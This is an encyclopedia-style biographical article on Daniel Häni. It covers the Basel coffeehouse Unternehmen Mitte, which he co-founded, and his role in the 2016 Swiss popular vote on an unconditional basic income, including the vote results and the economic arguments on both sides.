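# Daniel Häni: Basel coffeehouse founder and basic income campaigner

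## A coffeehouse in a former bank: the Unternehmen Mitte since 1998

Daniel Häni, born in 1966, is a Swiss entrepreneur who co-founded the Unternehmen Mitte, a coffeehouse and cultural venue in a former bank in Basel. He also helped start the campaign that led to Switzerland's national vote on an unconditional basic income in June 2016. Such an income is a regular payment to every person, high enough to live on, with no means test and no duty to work.

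The proposal, which failed, came to a vote through a popular initiative, the Swiss procedure by which citizens can force a national vote on a change to the constitution. An initiative's backers have eighteen months to collect 100,000 valid signatures. The change passes only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons accept it.

The coffeehouse is older than the campaign and became its base in 2006. Häni still helps to run it. Most accounts of its history come from the company itself, so the few outside accounts are valuable.

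### From the Villa Epoque to Gerbergasse 30

*Freiraum in Basel seit 1968*, by Miozzari, Rudin and colleagues, places Häni in the city's movement for "free spaces", where an alternative culture could organise itself. In the 1980s activists occupied buildings and the police cleared them, most famously in June 1988 at the Alte Stadtgärtnerei, a former municipal nursery. From the 1990s on, many in the movement preferred legal solutions and agreements with private partners.

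Häni's early projects were part of that turn. He helped launch the Werkraum Schlotterbeck, one of the shared workspaces of the period. The artist Ronald Wüthrich and the cantonal politician Markus Ritter were also involved in it. Häni worked with the architect Barbara Buser on the Gedankenbank (literally "bank of thoughts"), the Villa Epoque and the Unternehmen Mitte. Buser later set up firms and organisations that convert disused sites around Basel, including the Gundeldingerfeld and the Walzwerk in Münchenstein. Miozzari and colleagues trace these firms and organisations back to her work with Häni.

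The Villa Epoque was the immediate forerunner. *Milestones*, a chronology on Unternehmen Mitte's website, dates the purchase of the bank building to November 1998 and the founding of the limited company, Unternehmen Mitte GmbH, to 17 December. A torchlight procession then led from the Villa Epoque to the new address, Gerbergasse 30. Other accounts confirm the year, but the exact day and the torches come only from the company.

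Häni, Georg Hasler and Thomas Tschopp founded the business. Hübscher (2023), in *Mitten in der Kaffeewelt*, a report for a trade magazine, writes that they had worked for sensible interim uses of buildings and for exchange across social classes. Iannello (2023), in *La più grande caffetteria svizzera è bio*, names the same three founders. Neither source includes Buser, so she was probably a collaborator in the wider project. The name describes the business but is also a pun, because *Unternehmen* means both "enterprise" and "to undertake", and the founders wanted to undertake something in the middle of Basel.

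They moved into a showpiece building, which the Schweizerische Volksbank, a bank founded in 1869, began constructing in 1912 on the site of five older plots. Hermann Neukomm's design borrows from French Baroque town palaces. In *Gerbergasse 30 / Gerbergässlein 3* (2022), the canton's heritage office, the Kantonale Denkmalpflege, rates the surviving interior highly, citing the large skylight over the counter hall, the meeting rooms, the vaults and the polished stone. Tschopp renovated the house in 1999 with several architects. Much of the work consisted of removing later layers to uncover the original panelling and parquet, according to Unternehmen Mitte's *Architecture*.

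The opening date depends on what counts as the opening. Hübscher and Iannello both give 1999. The company's chronology has an April entry for two bars, "fumare" and "non fumare" (Italian for "to smoke" and "not to smoke"), and a January entry for the "grand opening" of the coffeehouse. It lists the years separately from the events, but matching them in order gives April 1999 for the bars and January 2001 for the coffeehouse. Guests were probably drinking coffee in the building from the spring of 1999, nearly two years before the hall formally opened.

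The Kantonale Denkmalpflege says the bank stayed until 2002, which is hard to reconcile with the coffeehouse opening there in 1998. Hübscher says the bank left before the turn of the millennium. The bank may have kept some rooms for a time, or the 2002 date may be a mistake.

### The loan, the landlord and the lease

The Edith Maryon Foundation, a non-profit that protects land and buildings from speculation, acquired the former bank in 1998 with the help of an earmarked loan, as Unternehmen Mitte's *Edith Maryon Foundation* explains. The foundation has been the landlord ever since, and the founders' company rents the building and runs the business inside it. The founders are often described as buyers, although they did not become owners. Hübscher writes that they were able to buy the bank in partnership with the foundation, and the English-language profile in Purpose Economy's *unternehmen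 mitte* uses similar wording.

This keeps the building off the market. The foundation holds its land permanently to preserve its social use and allows exceptions only under its own regulations, according to the statement of purpose reproduced in onlineinfo.ch's *Stiftung Edith Maryon*.

The lease extends the same idea to the tenant. Purpose Economy reports that the foundation lets the building to the company only on condition that nobody can sell the company and that its profits go back into the business and its purpose. Most commercial landlords care about the rent and the condition of the building, but this one also has a say in what the tenant does with its shares and earnings. A shareholder who wanted to sell would have little to offer a buyer anyway, because the company doesn't own its famous hall. How tight the restriction is in practice depends on the wording of a private contract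 and on the foundation's willingness to enforce it. Purpose Economy promotes this kind of arrangement, so it is not a neutral source.

The arrangement is now called steward-ownership, which means that nobody can sell the company for private gain and its profits serve its purpose. The term dates only from 2015, when the Purpose Foundation began to promote the model. Häni and his partners describe their company as steward-owned, applying the term retrospectively to a lease from 1998.

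The company still has owners in the ordinary legal sense. According to Iannello, by early 2023 these were Häni, Pola Rapatt and Theresa Prüssen, and no longer included Hasler and Tschopp. The company's chronology, if its years and events are again matched in order, records a "shareholder quota of more than 50%" in the limited company for April 2018. This makes no literal sense, because shareholders always hold all of a company. The original entry may have used the German word for female shareholders, *Gesellschafterinnen*, a distinction that an English translation would lose. The entry would then mark when women became the majority of the partners. This is a guess, though it would fit with two of the three owners being women in 2023.

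### Sitting without ordering

Nobody has to buy anything at the Unternehmen Mitte. Tap water is free, and a guest can sit and work undisturbed in the hall for eight hours, Rapatt told Hübscher. She calls drinking coffee and simply being there the cultural event of the house. Häni later likened this free seating to a basic income.

The coffeehouse does have rules, which differ from room to room, and small signs show what each area is for. In the big hall, guests fetch their own drinks. In the small café by the entrance, staff serve at the table, laptops are forbidden, and guests are expressly invited to talk to one another. The company also rents out a salon, a long hall and the old vault, and there are offices and studios upstairs. Its landlord, the Edith Maryon Foundation, moved into the second floor in 2018.

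Three people manage the business. Rapatt looks after the finances, Prüssen runs the coffeehouse and personnel, and Häni handles projects. Häni and Rapatt share communications. Unternehmen Mitte's *About Us* gives Häni's role as "Co-founder, management, vision", and Unternehmen Mitte's *Work With Us* asks applicants to address their letters to him. Rapatt told Hübscher that the company never draws up a budget, because a budget restricts creativity and makes people lose sight of the whole. Profits go back into whatever needs money at the time.

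The coffeehouse is a substantial business despite its relaxed habits. Iannello reports a turnover of 5 million euros for 2022 and 86 employees; Hübscher reports 80 employees. The usual figure for visitors is about a thousand a day, and Unternehmen Mitte's *Kaffeehaus Mitte* gives more than a thousand every day since 1999. Such a round figure, unchanged for two decades, invites some doubt, but it can be roughly checked against the coffee used. Hübscher reports about five tonnes of raw beans a year and Iannello 80 kilograms of coffee a week, which agree after allowing for weight lost in roasting. At around eight grams a cup, 80 kilograms makes some 10,000 cups a week, or 1,400 a day including the coffee stands, so a thousand guests a day is plausible. (Iannello's own conversion, 1,005 cups a week, seems to be missing a digit.)

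The house opens 363 days a year, so 5 million euros comes to a little under 14 euros for each of the thousand daily visitors. Part of that money presumably comes from catering, market stands and room hire, and the average doesn't show how many people order nothing. Still, letting people sit without ordering has evidently not stopped guests from spending.

The company likes to call itself Switzerland's largest coffeehouse, and both trade magazines repeat this. Purpose Economy claims only the largest in the city.

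### After the cigarettes

In its early years, the coffeehouse did not focus especially on coffee. Prüssen, who joined about ten years before Hübscher's visit, describes the first decade as rather existentialist, with coffee and cigarettes, and a lot of beer in the evening. The two bars were named after smoking and not smoking. When the smoking ban of 2010 ended that period, the coffeehouse needed another attraction.

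Benjamin Hohlmann, a law graduate who had come to the coffeehouse at 24, became a partner and general manager in 2010, according to a customer profile by the telecoms company Swisscom. He improved the coffee and started a coffee academy in the side rooms as a sideline. The coffeehouse's chronology dates the academy's formal founding to a November, probably in 2011, which fits a project that began small the year before.

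Hohlmann left after ten years and moved the academy, which had outgrown the Unternehmen Mitte, into his own company, Kaffeemacher GmbH. By then more than 500 people a year were taking its courses. Hübscher dates the company to 2016, while Swisscom dates it to January 2017. The chronology gives December 2016, so the two dates are probably only weeks apart. The parting seems to have been friendly, or at least businesslike, because Kaffeemacher still roasts the coffee for the Unternehmen Mitte and trains its staff. New baristas take a one-day course there and can add a two-day course on machine settings and milk.

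The company next switched to organic lemonade and milk, roughly a decade before it applied for a certificate. By the time it applied, about 95 per cent of what the kitchen used was organic. Rapatt told Iannello that she had to find certified suppliers for more than a thousand ingredients, and called the application one of the hardest periods of her working life. The company received the certificate in March 2022.

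The coffee took longer to become organic. In *Not everything is organic, but organic is everything*, an interview published by Unternehmen Mitte, Prüssen acknowledged that only the half of the blend from India and Peru was certified. The rest came from a Brazilian cooperative that had yet to convert. Iannello reported that the first organic beans from Brazil would arrive in March 2023, and the company now describes the whole blend as organic. In the same interview, Rapatt said that certification involves a lot of paperwork, and that produce from small farmers who cannot afford it has to be labelled as not organic, as do mushrooms picked in the forest. She would prefer to make sellers declare the toxins in their food instead.

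The energy crisis came in the same year as the certificate. On 28 October 2022 the Swiss public broadcaster SRF ran a consumer report on an electricity price "shock" at Basel's largest coffeehouse. Unternehmen Mitte's *Press* lists the report. The turnover of 5 million euros does not show how much of the year's earnings went to electricity. A company that reinvests every profit at once and works without a budget appears to have little protection against such an increase.

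### The coffee stand on the Rhine

The company also sells coffee outdoors. The idea came from Rapatt, who wanted more freedom than she had at the bar, and by early 2023 the company was running mobile stands at four places in the city. One was on the Oberer Rheinweg, a public riverside promenade where the canton of Basel-Stadt decides who may trade. When the canton put the site out to tender, another bidder won.

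On 10 March 2023 the company appealed. Its statement, Unternehmen Mitte's *Appeal submitted* (2023), accuses the canton's building department, under the government councillor Esther Keller, of gross procedural errors:

- The tender documents did not explain how much each criterion would count. In the decision some of the published criteria played no part, while new ones appeared.
- Officials corresponded with the winning bidder several times during the process and made recommendations that improved its application. They also had it submit its waste plan to the environment office for review, and waste and energy then proved decisive.
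- The contract went to a limited company that was not yet in the commercial register, and officials blacked out the names of the people behind it.

The company wanted the contract, or at least a new tender. Rapatt and a lawyer delivered the appeal and about 1,500 signatures to the department.

This account comes entirely from a losing bidder, and the signatures show that the stand was popular, not whether the tender was fair. The most serious charge is coaching. Asking a bidder to clarify a waste plan may be ordinary administrative work, but it becomes unfair if officials help only one bidder. Withholding names can also be routine data protection. The canton's general position is easier to establish than its answer to these charges. *Bewirtschaftung eines Verkaufsstandes* (2023), a guide to running stalls on public ground by the Bau- und Verkehrsdepartement des Kantons Basel-Stadt, sets out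 an application procedure and selection criteria for everyone who wants a pitch. It dates from September, six months after the appeal, and does not deal with the dispute.

The *Basler Zeitung* reported on 7 March that the site would stay empty for the time being, and its headline on 5 April described a simple tender that had got completely out of hand. The company's website has listed weekend opening hours for a stand on the Rhine, but without a date or an exact location, so the listing does not show who won the tender.

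## With Enno Schmidt to a national vote, 2006–2016

Basic income already had supporters in Switzerland when Häni took it up. The Swiss branch of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association that promotes the idea, dates from 2001. In 2010 another group tried to force a vote on a basic income funded by energy levies, but collected too few signatures. *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Für ein bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen»* (2014) recounts this history. In this message, the Federal Council (Schweizerischer Bundesrat), Switzerland's government, rejected the later proposal that Häni helped to launch.

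### Götz Werner at the coffeehouse

How Häni came to the idea of a basic income is poorly documented, and so is his first meeting with Enno Schmidt, the artist and film-maker who became his campaign partner. The best evidence is a newspaper interview with Götz Werner, the founder of the German drugstore chain dm.

When Andreas Möckli interviewed Werner for the *Basler Zeitung* in 2006, he mentioned that the Unternehmen Mitte had recently held a series of events on basic income and that Werner had given a talk there. This was probably the ten-day series in Basel that Häni mentioned ten years later in an interview with Spiegel Online, translated in the Grazian Archive's *Unconditional basic income*. It is unclear whether Werner's talk won Häni over or Häni invited him because he was already convinced. The second seems more likely, since few hosts give ten days to a subject that is new to them.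 Werner could still have been the original influence, because his public campaign dates from 2005, according to Hinweis Hamburg's *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*.

Werner, an unusual advocate for paying people without requiring work, had opened his first shop in 1973 and by 2006 had about 1,500 branches and 23,000 employees. He told Möckli that many people had an "income place" rather than a workplace, because they clung to a job that didn't suit them for fear of losing the money. He thought everybody had a right to an income, but not to a job under someone else's orders. He suggested about 800 euros a month for Germany, which would replace existing benefits and part of each wage. He wanted to pay for it by phasing out taxes on income and raising value added tax by one percentage point a year, to 44 per cent after 25 years.

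He took the tax idea from Rudolf Steiner, the founder of the spiritual movement anthroposophy, who in a 1919 lecture in Zurich had proposed taxing spending instead of income. Häni may have known Steiner's ideas independently, as he has since written for the anthroposophical weekly Das Goetheanum.

Werner stayed close to the campaign. He appeared in Häni and Schmidt's film, and in April 2014 he and Häni discussed basic income on Bavarian television, as BIEN reported. His tax plan also lasted. Lieberkind's summary of an interview Häni gave to Swedish Radio in August 2013 describes a basic income financed mainly through a sales tax. Werner died in February 2022, aged 78. By then he and his wife had endowed a professorship in Freiburg, the plan for which grew out of a lecture on basic income, according to the University of Freiburg's *Initiator and promoter of the Götz Werner Chair of Economic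 Policy* (2022).

### The film and the groups around it

Schmidt, born in Germany in 1958, lives in Basel. The Real News Network describes him as one of the two founders of the Initiative Grundeinkommen, the group through which he and Häni promoted basic income from 2006. It was a platform that spread information, mostly online, and was not yet a popular initiative, despite its name.

Its main product was a film, *Grundeinkommen – ein Kulturimpuls* ("Basic income: a cultural impulse"). BIEN dates it to 17 September 2008. The entry in the film database RMDB, *The Basic income, a cultural impulse*, gives a date two months later and a length of 98 minutes, and credits Schmidt and Häni as joint directors. The film opens by likening an income to the wind beneath one's wings, then mixes statistics and diagrams with the opinions of sociologists, supermarket workers, bankers, artists, business leaders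 and passers-by.

Much of the film deals with practical objections, such as who would do the dirty work, who would get out of bed, and who would pay. Its funding proposal is essentially Werner's: a single tax on consumption in place of income tax. The film also compares the struggle for basic income with the campaigns against child labour and for women's votes. Schmidt later made a similar comparison with slavery, whose defenders had warned that abolition would be bad for business. These examples show that respectable opinion can be wrong about a reform, but they don't prove that basic income is a good one. The comparison with women's suffrage is also limited because giving women the vote didn't require a new tax.

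The film had English subtitles, and discussion groups used it while the campaign was collecting signatures. It had more than a million viewings according to Schmidt's biography at The Real News Network, a figure that probably comes from Schmidt himself. The film also changed how others saw Häni, and in 2009 the Berlin newspaper taz introduced him as a coffeehouse owner and film-maker. Joerimann (2016) reviewed the book Häni wrote with the philosopher Philip Kovce and found most of its arguments in Häni's earlier work, often done with Schmidt, and above all in this film.

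Two more organisations followed. Häni co-founded the Kulturimpuls Foundation, which shares its name with the film's subtitle. Schmidt founded the campaign group Generation Grundeinkommen, according to a news item reproduced in grundeinkommen.ch's *Interview mit Enno Schmidt bei Ruptly TV*. The groups drew on the same small circle of people. A conference programme from January 2014, available from the Embassy of Japan in Switzerland, lists Pola Rapatt, now a co-owner of the coffeehouse, under Generation Grundeinkommen, and Häni as co-founder of the Initiative Grundeinkommen. It also lists Werner and Schmidt.

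### Why a "cultural impulse"

Häni explained the phrase to Dorothee Schulte-Basta in October 2013. He said that people in Germany debated basic income as social policy, while the Swiss could talk about it more freely because they had direct democracy and "no financial poverty".

Häni wanted to change what people understood by work. He started with people whose needs were already met and asked what they would do if nobody could take their income away, whereas social policy starts with who lacks money, how much, and what the state should ask in return. He thought a public vote was useful whatever its outcome, because it made everyone think about the question. "During a vote, the result is not so important," he told Schulte-Basta. He wanted supporters to be able to recite all the arguments against basic income, and opponents all the arguments for it.

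Schmidt made the same argument to the American broadcaster PBS. In *How a 'stupid painter from Switzerland' is revolutionizing work* (Schmidt, 2014), he said that the aim was to develop social life, "not because things are so bad", and that basic income was an idea, not a finished model. He also insisted that it was the opposite of communism and would make markets freer.

This approach let the two men appeal to business people as well as the left, and they did not have to defend a detailed plan. But Häni was wrong to say that Switzerland had no poverty, since its cantons and communes pay social assistance to people who cannot support themselves. The proposal would also have greatly changed pensions, benefits and taxes, so opponents had good reason to judge it as social policy, as did some supporters. Silvia Schenker, a Social Democrat from Basel, defended it in parliament by arguing that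 there were no jobs for many of the people whom welfare offices were trying to push into work.

### Eight people and three clauses

The Schweizerische Bundeskanzlei's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Für ein bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen»* (2012), the official launch notice, lists the popular initiative's eight committee members as Gabriel Barta, Häni, Christian Müller, Ursula Piffaretti, Ina Praetorius, Franziska Schläpfer, Oswald Sigg and Daniel Straub. Sigg had been the government's spokesman, and Praetorius is a theologian. Schmidt was not a member. Withdrawing the initiative required a majority of the committee, so Häni could not do it alone.

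The notice appeared in the official gazette on 11 April 2012, which gave the committee until 11 October 2013 to collect the required 100,000 signatures. The proposed Article 110a of the constitution had three clauses:

1. The Confederation ensures the introduction of an unconditional basic income.
2. The basic income is to let the whole population live in dignity and take part in public life.
3. The law settles the details, in particular the funding and the amount.

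The initiative's text contained no figure, but the committee suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults, and 625 for children and teenagers, as a basis for discussion. These sums weren't binding, but the government used them to work out the cost, and journalists quoted them as if they were part of the proposal. The open text suited campaigners who wanted a debate, but it also meant that voters couldn't know what they would get or pay.

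### Eight million coins

Markus Härtl, a member of the campaign's board, said in Bremen in April 2016 that the signature drive had slumped at times, according to Gabriele Schmidt's *Grundeinkommen für alle* (2016). By August 2013, however, the campaign had more than 116,000 validated signatures. It submitted 126,701 on 4 October, a week before the deadline, and officials accepted 126,408, according to the Schweizerische Bundeskanzlei's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Für ein bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen»* (2013).

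That day the campaigners tipped eight million five-Rappen coins, one for every inhabitant of Switzerland, onto the Bundesplatz, the square in front of the parliament building in Bern. The coins were worth 400,000 francs. Photographs show Häni with a shovel and people picnicking on the money. The heap gave editors around the world a more striking picture than a delivery of paper would have. Gsteiger (2019) writes in *Kein Ja, aber breite Diskussionen zur Vision eines Grundeinkommens*, an account for the University of Bern's database of Swiss votes, that the campaign had no realistic chance of winning but drew a great deal of media attention from that day on.

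### Rejection in Bern

The Federal Council rejected the initiative on 27 August 2014 and offered no counter-proposal. It called a dignified life for everyone a legitimate aim, but doubted that a basic income would achieve it. It expected a basic income to seriously damage the economy, the social security system and social cohesion, and estimated the additional taxes at 153 billion francs a year.

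Parliament opposed the initiative just as clearly. Nearly a fifth of the members of the National Council, the lower house, spoke in the September 2015 debate, according to the Parlamentsdienste's *Für ein bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*. One opponent compared the initiative to a hand grenade without its pin. Schenker's motion to recommend a yes vote lost by 146 votes to 14, with 12 abstentions. Her party voted against it by 23 to 10, while the Greens narrowly backed it.

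In the final votes on 18 December 2015, the National Council recommended rejection by 157 to 19, with 16 abstentions, and the Council of States, the upper house, did so by 40 to 1, with three abstentions. The third clause left the amount and the funding to legislation, so a parliament that opposed the idea would have decided both if voters had approved it.

The campaigners opened the last stretch by giving a thousand ten-franc notes to commuters at Zurich's main station, another stunt about money that again brought wide coverage. On 27 March the newspaper *SonntagsBlick* ran the headline "Grossmeister des Polit-Theaters" ("grand master of political theatre"), which is listed in *Media Archive*, Unternehmen Mitte's list of press coverage of Häni. Almost all the parties recommended a no vote. Only the Greens recommended a yes vote, and the small Party of Labour left its supporters free to choose.

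### The vote of 5 June 2016

The initiative lost by 1,897,528 votes to 568,660, with 23.1 per cent in favour. Every canton rejected it. Turnout was 46.95 per cent, according to the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 5. Juni 2016* (2016); Gsteiger's figure of 46.4 appears to be a mistake.

Support was strongest in Basel-Stadt and the French-speaking west, and weakest in Appenzell Innerrhoden and central Switzerland. The table shows the yes vote and the number of signatures in each canton, with rates based on the 2016 electorate.

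| Canton | Valid signatures | Signatures per 100 voters | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel-Stadt | 12,042 | 10.5 | 36.0% |
| Geneva | 5,548 | 2.2 | 34.7% |
| Jura | 1,320 | 2.5 | 34.4% |
| Neuchâtel | 2,062 | 1.8 | 31.2% |
| Zurich | 37,174 | 4.1 | 25.1% |
| Basel-Landschaft | 7,545 | 4.0 | 22.9% |
| Appenzell Innerrhoden | 64 | 0.5 | 12.6% |
| Switzerland | 126,408 | 2.4 | 23.1% |

A strong signature drive did not reliably lead to more yes votes. Basel-Landschaft, which borders Häni's base in Basel-Stadt, supplied signatures at well above the national rate but voted almost exactly like the rest of the country. Geneva, Jura and Neuchâtel supplied few signatures, yet about a third of their voters said yes. The strong result in Basel-Stadt therefore probably reflects the city's usual left-wing leanings as well as Häni's years of campaigning there.

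Within the canton, the yes vote was 38.4 per cent in the city of Basel but only 22.3 per cent in the suburb of Riehen. The Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 5. Juni 2016* (2016) reports yes majorities at the city's three polling stations, but only about 3,300 people cast valid votes there. Most people in Basel vote by post, and the postal voters clearly rejected the initiative.

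In May 2016 Häni told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that a yes vote of 15 per cent would be a success, although polls already put support at around 20 per cent, as the translated article in Der Spiegel's *Unconditional Basic Income* reports. He also said that an editor in Basel had predicted 5 per cent at most. The result was well above both figures, and many newspapers called it respectable for such a radical idea. It fell short of the 30 per cent that Schmidt, in 2014, thought would be enough to change a few things. He recalled that the army had lost standing after 36 per cent voted to abolish it in the 1980s. Two other initiatives, on public services and transport funding, also failed that day but did better, with 32 and 29 per cent.

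Häni's larger aim, though, was to make people form an opinion, and the official count offers some evidence that he succeeded. Fewer than 1% of voters left the question on basic income blank, compared with about 2% to 3.5% for the four other questions that day. Part of the difference may be because basic income is easier to have a view on than transport funding.

### Häni's share of the credit

Häni was the campaign's most visible figure, but several groups worked for the initiative independently. The Federal Council treated the committee and the Initiative Grundeinkommen as separate bodies with separate websites, and counted the Initiative Grundeinkommen among the supporters. Häni belonged to both. By the time the signatures were in, the committee's official address was Straub's in Zurich. To interpret the initiative's three clauses, the Federal Council consulted the committee's website and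 a book by Müller and Straub.

Journalists tended to name a single leader of the campaign, but not always the same one. *Der Spiegel* named Häni and considered him ideal for the role because he was obsessed enough to carry others along and realistic enough to expect many more years of work. PBS named Schmidt, who dealt with much of the English-language press. Häni has since published his own account in *Das Bedingungslose Grundeinkommen als zivilgesellschaftliche Vision* (Häni, 2023), whose title presents basic income as a vision of civil society.

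Häni's influence shows most clearly in the signatures. Basel-Stadt had about 2 per cent of Swiss voters but supplied nearly 10 per cent of the signatures. Häni cannot take credit for all of these, since Schmidt, Rapatt and other campaigners were also based in the city. But even without the signatures from the two Basel cantons, the initiative would have had 106,821, less than 7 per cent more than it needed to force a vote.

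## The case made with Philip Kovce: work, machines and money

Philip Kovce is a German philosopher and economist, born in 1986, twenty years after Häni. In the year of the vote he was doing research at the Philosophicum in Basel and at Witten/Herdecke University in Germany. He also wrote for newspapers and radio.

Häni and Kovce published *Was fehlt, wenn alles da ist?* ("What is missing when everything is there?") in 2015, with the heap of coins from Bern on the cover. The title assumes that a country as rich as Switzerland already produces enough for everybody. Häni and Kovce think people still lack the security to decide for themselves what to do with their time. The book consists largely of questions, and Spiegel Online's interviewer pointed out that some of its answers contradict each other.

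*Was würdest du arbeiten, wenn für dein Einkommen gesorgt wäre?* ("What work would you do if your income were taken care of?"), a short manifesto, followed in 2017. It argues that most people decide what to do and how to earn a living in a single step, and that they would choose better if they could make the two decisions separately.

In 2019 Kovce also co-edited a Suhrkamp anthology of key texts on basic income with Birger Priddat, a professor of economics and philosophy who rejects the idea.

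The clearest short versions of the case are Spiegel Online's January 2016 interview with Häni and Kovce and Markus Brauck's article about Häni in *Der Spiegel* that May. Both are in the Grazian Archive.

### Needs without conditions

The January interview took its headline from Häni's starting point, that people should get what they need to live. The interviewer objected that Germany and Switzerland already help anyone who cannot support themselves. Häni replied that this condition was the problem. Conditions can be stimulating, he said, but not when a person's existence depends on them. Kovce pointed to Hartz IV, Germany's benefit for the long-term unemployed at the time. He thought it degrading to make people prove their need again and again, and absurd to push them into work whether or not the work made sense.

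Häni sees basic income as a liberal position. When a Liechtenstein newspaper asked him in April 2016 whether he was a communist, he laughed and said that communism and socialism had not been unconditional. He thinks a labour market is free only if people can afford to stay out of it.

The argument is stronger against a duty to work than against a means test. To ensure that nobody goes without what they need, the state could pay everyone who has too little and ask nothing in return, without also paying millionaires. Kovce's point that checks are degrading partly answers this objection, but it could also support making the checks simpler and more polite.

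The two men also set the level of need high, at 1,500 euros a month for an adult in Germany, where Hartz IV paid an average of 500 to 550 euros, including housing. Häni replied that each case cost the state far more than the claimant received, because of supervision and management. Kovce added that the sum had to be high enough for people to refuse a job and to think about something other than their own survival. That is a reasonable definition of freedom, but it goes well beyond Häni's starting point of what a person "absolutely needs".

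The Swiss government doubted that much bureaucracy would disappear. According to *Fragen und Antworten zum bedingungslosen Grundeinkommen* (2016), a briefing by the Federal Social Insurance Office, a basic income would replace old-age and disability pensions up to its own amount and nearly all social assistance payments. Officials would still have to assess people who needed additional benefits, such as those requiring a lot of care. The government also thought that paying people who contributed nothing would offend many citizens' sense of justice.

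### "And you?"

When doubters say a basic income would make people lazy, Häni's favourite reply is to ask whether they would give up their own jobs. If they say no, he asks why they expect others to. He told Brauck that he had hardly ever met anyone who would stop working, yet everybody worried that others would. He thinks the real issue is whether people can bear to see others receive what they need without being useful in a way society approves of.

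Surveys support the first half of this. Attac (2016) cited a Demoscope poll of 1,076 Swiss people in which most said they would carry on working. But people are poor at predicting what they would do in a situation they have never been in, and they may not want to tell an interviewer they would rather stay at home. "Carry on working" can also mean working three days a week instead of five.

Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute for economic research, made a different objection in Brauck's article. He said that people do the jobs nobody likes only because they need the money. He called basic income an elite phenomenon, promoted mostly by people who have found that they work better the freer they are. This weakens Häni's question, since the people who interview a campaigner or attend his talks tend to have interesting jobs, and their answers are weak evidence of what slaughterhouse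 workers would do.

Thomas Straubhaar, a Hamburg economist who supports basic income, answered that if nobody had to cut up pork to survive, employers would have to pay more for the work or buy machines to do it. That is probably right for many jobs, and some would call it the main benefit of the reform. Higher pay would also make some goods and services more expensive, including care, which is hard to automate. Straubhaar's 2007 calculations were for 600 or 800 euros a month, around half of what Häni and Kovce wanted, so his version would have left people under much more pressure to earn.

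### The coffeehouse and the pilot study

Häni offers his own business as evidence. He told Brauck that his guests reward the freedom to sit without ordering and don't abuse it. He charges as much as anywhere else in Basel. He says people are tired of always having to do something.

The business shows that people will pay for things without being forced to, but it is weak evidence about paid work. Guests sit for free but pay for their coffee, and an unused chair costs Häni almost nothing to give away. A basic income of 2,500 francs a month would be more like giving every guest free coffee and lunch at other guests' expense. People also come to a café because they enjoy it. A better test would be whether enough of the staff would still turn up to clean the toilets if their income were secure.

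Researchers in Germany have since tested the question on people with jobs. The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin) and the association Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") ran the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen with researchers from the University of Cologne and a Max Planck institute. About 140,000 private donors paid for it. The project gave 122 people 1,200 euros a month for three years from June 2021, with no conditions. The researchers compared them with about 1,580 people who did not receive the money. At the start, all the recipients were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had net incomes of 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month.

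The researchers published the results in April 2025. Recipients went on working about 40 hours a week on average, the same as the comparison group. They were more satisfied with their lives, saved more and changed jobs more often.

This is better evidence for Häni than any survey, because it records what people did when they had the money. It still leaves Fuest's objection largely unanswered. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, so they had good reason not to give up their careers. They were too few to change wages or leave an employer short of cleaners, and their more frequent job changes are consistent with both Fuest's worry and Häni's hopes. Most importantly, donors paid for the scheme, so recipients kept all their earnings on top of the 1,200 euros, which they would not have done under the model the Swiss campaigners proposed.

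### A salary of 6,000 francs

Kovce called funding "the best of all the wrong questions". He thought the decisive issue was whether people would become more or less productive. If the economy produced as much as before, it could pay for a basic income, because the same total would reach people in a different way.

Häni explains this with the example of someone who earns 6,000 francs a month. That person would receive 2,500 of it as basic income and 3,500 as pay. For Germany he used a wage of 3,500 euros, of which the employer would pay only 2,000. He told Brauck that most people's income would stay the same and the change would be in their heads, because they would no longer fear for their livelihood.

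The government's Bundesamt für Sozialversicherungen illustrated the same model in *System des Grundeinkommens*, a diagram based on the campaigners' proposals. In this model, the state takes all earnings up to 2,500 francs and pays everyone 2,500 francs. The last column of the table below, calculated from the diagram's figures, shows how much better off each person is than they would be without a job.

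| Monthly earnings | Taken by the state | Earnings kept | Basic income | Total | Gain from having the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2,500 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 6,000 | 3,500 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | – |

The person with no income, in the diagram a housewife who receives no benefits, would gain the full 2,500 francs. Someone on social assistance would gain much less money, because the basic income would replace that assistance, but would no longer have to satisfy a welfare office. The person earning 1,500 francs would gain 1,000, and would still have 2,500 after resigning.

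Reiner Eichenberger, an economist at the University of Fribourg, criticised the model in a 2016 debate with Häni. He put its net cost at 150 billion francs a year. He said raising that much would require tax rates of 70 to 100 per cent, which would destroy the incentive to work.

The government's figures show where the two men part. It estimated the total cost at 208 billion francs a year, based on the population in 2012, and the campaigners' own estimate was about 200 billion. The money was to come from three sources:

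- 128 billion from the levy on earnings
- 55 billion from social benefits that the basic income would replace
- 25 billion from new taxes or spending cuts

Subtracting the benefits that the basic income would replace leaves 153 billion francs, almost exactly Eichenberger's figure. Häni in effect counts only 25 billion of this as a new burden, because workers get the other 128 billion back. His example compares a worker's income before and after the reform, and he is right that the 6,000-franc earner loses nothing to the levy on that comparison. Eichenberger's point about incentives depends on comparing the same worker with and without a job. The worker receives the basic income either way, so the levy reduces the reward for working as any other tax would, at a rate of 100 per cent on the first 2,500 francs earned.

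If the state instead took half of all earnings up to 5,000 francs, work would pay again. The 6,000-franc earner would still pay 2,500, and the 1,500-franc earner would keep 750 and have 3,250 in total. But the state would collect less from everyone earning under 5,000 francs and would have to find the difference elsewhere.

Even the 6,000-franc earner would not quite break even. The government calculated that closing the 25-billion gap through value added tax would require raising the rate by eight percentage points, doubling the standard rate at the time. If shops passed on the whole increase, fully taxed goods would cost about 7 per cent more.

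All these sums assume that people would work as much as before, but the government expected low earners and part-time workers, many of them women, to give up their jobs. It thought this would widen the gap and push couples back towards traditional roles. It also expected more undeclared work. It estimated that 13 per cent of households would have a higher income if nobody changed their behaviour.

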